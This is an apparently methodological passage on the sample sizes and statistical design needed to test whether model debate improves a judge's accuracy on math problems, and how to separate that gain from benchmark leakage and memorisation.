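Collecting several answers to each problem makes a score less precise than collecting the same number of answers to different problems. *MathArena* collects four per problem and estimates the variance of a score p as p(1 − p) / N, where N is the total number of answers, or 120 for the AIME. This formula assumes the answers are independent, but a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. If the correlation between answers to the same problem is 0.5, the 120 answers are equivalent to only 120 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 48 independent ones. Even unlimited answers to the same 30 problems would be equivalent to no more than 60.

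It is much more efficient to use the same problems in both conditions. What matters then is how often the debate changes the verdict. If it corrects the judge on a share b of the problems and misleads it on a share c, the number of problems needed is

n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

With b = 0.15 and c = 0.05, the gain is still 10 points, but about 150 problems are enough. The full set of active ArXivMath questions would be just large enough, and a year of the four contests would provide slightly too few problems.

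Comparing two gains takes more problems than measuring one, because both gains are uncertain. Suppose debate raises the judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% on clean problems and from 72% to 82% on leaked ones. If different problems are used with and without debate, detecting the 10-point difference between the gains takes about 590 problems in each of the four groups. Using the same problems with and without debate reduces this to about 350 clean and 350 leaked problems. This assumes that debate corrects the judge's verdict on 25% of clean problems and misleads the judge on 5%, and that verdicts on leaked problems change as in the previous example. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many problems.

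MATH-500 is too small to detect the 10-point difference reliably. If a quarter of its problems had leaked, the share NVIDIA found in the training data it searched, there would be 125 leaked problems and 375 clean ones, and the chance of detecting the difference would be about 57%. Omni-MATH would provide more than 400 leaked problems even if only a tenth had leaked. If 4,000 problems remained for step 5, each random group would have 1,000, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points between two gains.

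These figures cover a single planned comparison. With three kinds of match, two models and several oversight methods, some differences will look significant by chance. The experimenter should choose the main comparison in advance and correct for the others. They should also repeat the further training with different random groups, since a single run may be unusual.

### Reading the open and closed results together

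The table gives four constructed outcomes, with oversight gains in points. It assumes enough problems to rule out chance.

| Open pair, old clean problems | Open pair, fresh problems | Closed pair, fresh problems | Closed pair, same old problems | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 | The method helps both pairs, and leaks make little difference |
| 12 | 11 | 12 | 3 | The closed judge has memorised many of the old answers |
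| 12 | 11 | 3 | 3 | The method helps the closed pair less, for reasons other than leaks |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 12 | The fresh problems differ in difficulty or kind |

In the second case, the old problems might also be too easy for the closed judge. Versions with new numbers can help distinguish this from memorisation. If the gain returns on those versions, memorisation is the better explanation, and if it stays at 3 points, the problems are probably too easy. The experimenter can also compare the drop with the effect of the planted problems in step 5, though a closed model may memorise more from the same number of copies.

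The third case could arise because the closed judge already catches most errors, because the critic is no better than the judge at spotting errors, or because the two models make the same mistakes. The experimenter can check the first two explanations by testing each model on its own and reading a sample of the verdicts. Searching the open models' training data further would not help here.

Agreement is easier to interpret, but two small gains with wide margins of error don't count as agreement. Nor does a similar gain in points always mean that the method works equally well. A judge that starts at 60% can gain up to 40 points, while one that starts at 90% can gain only 10. It is therefore worth also reporting the share of the judge's errors that the method removes:

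share removed = gain / (100 − accuracy alone)

Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% and raising it from 90% to 95% both halve the error rate, although the first gain is four times as large in percentage points.
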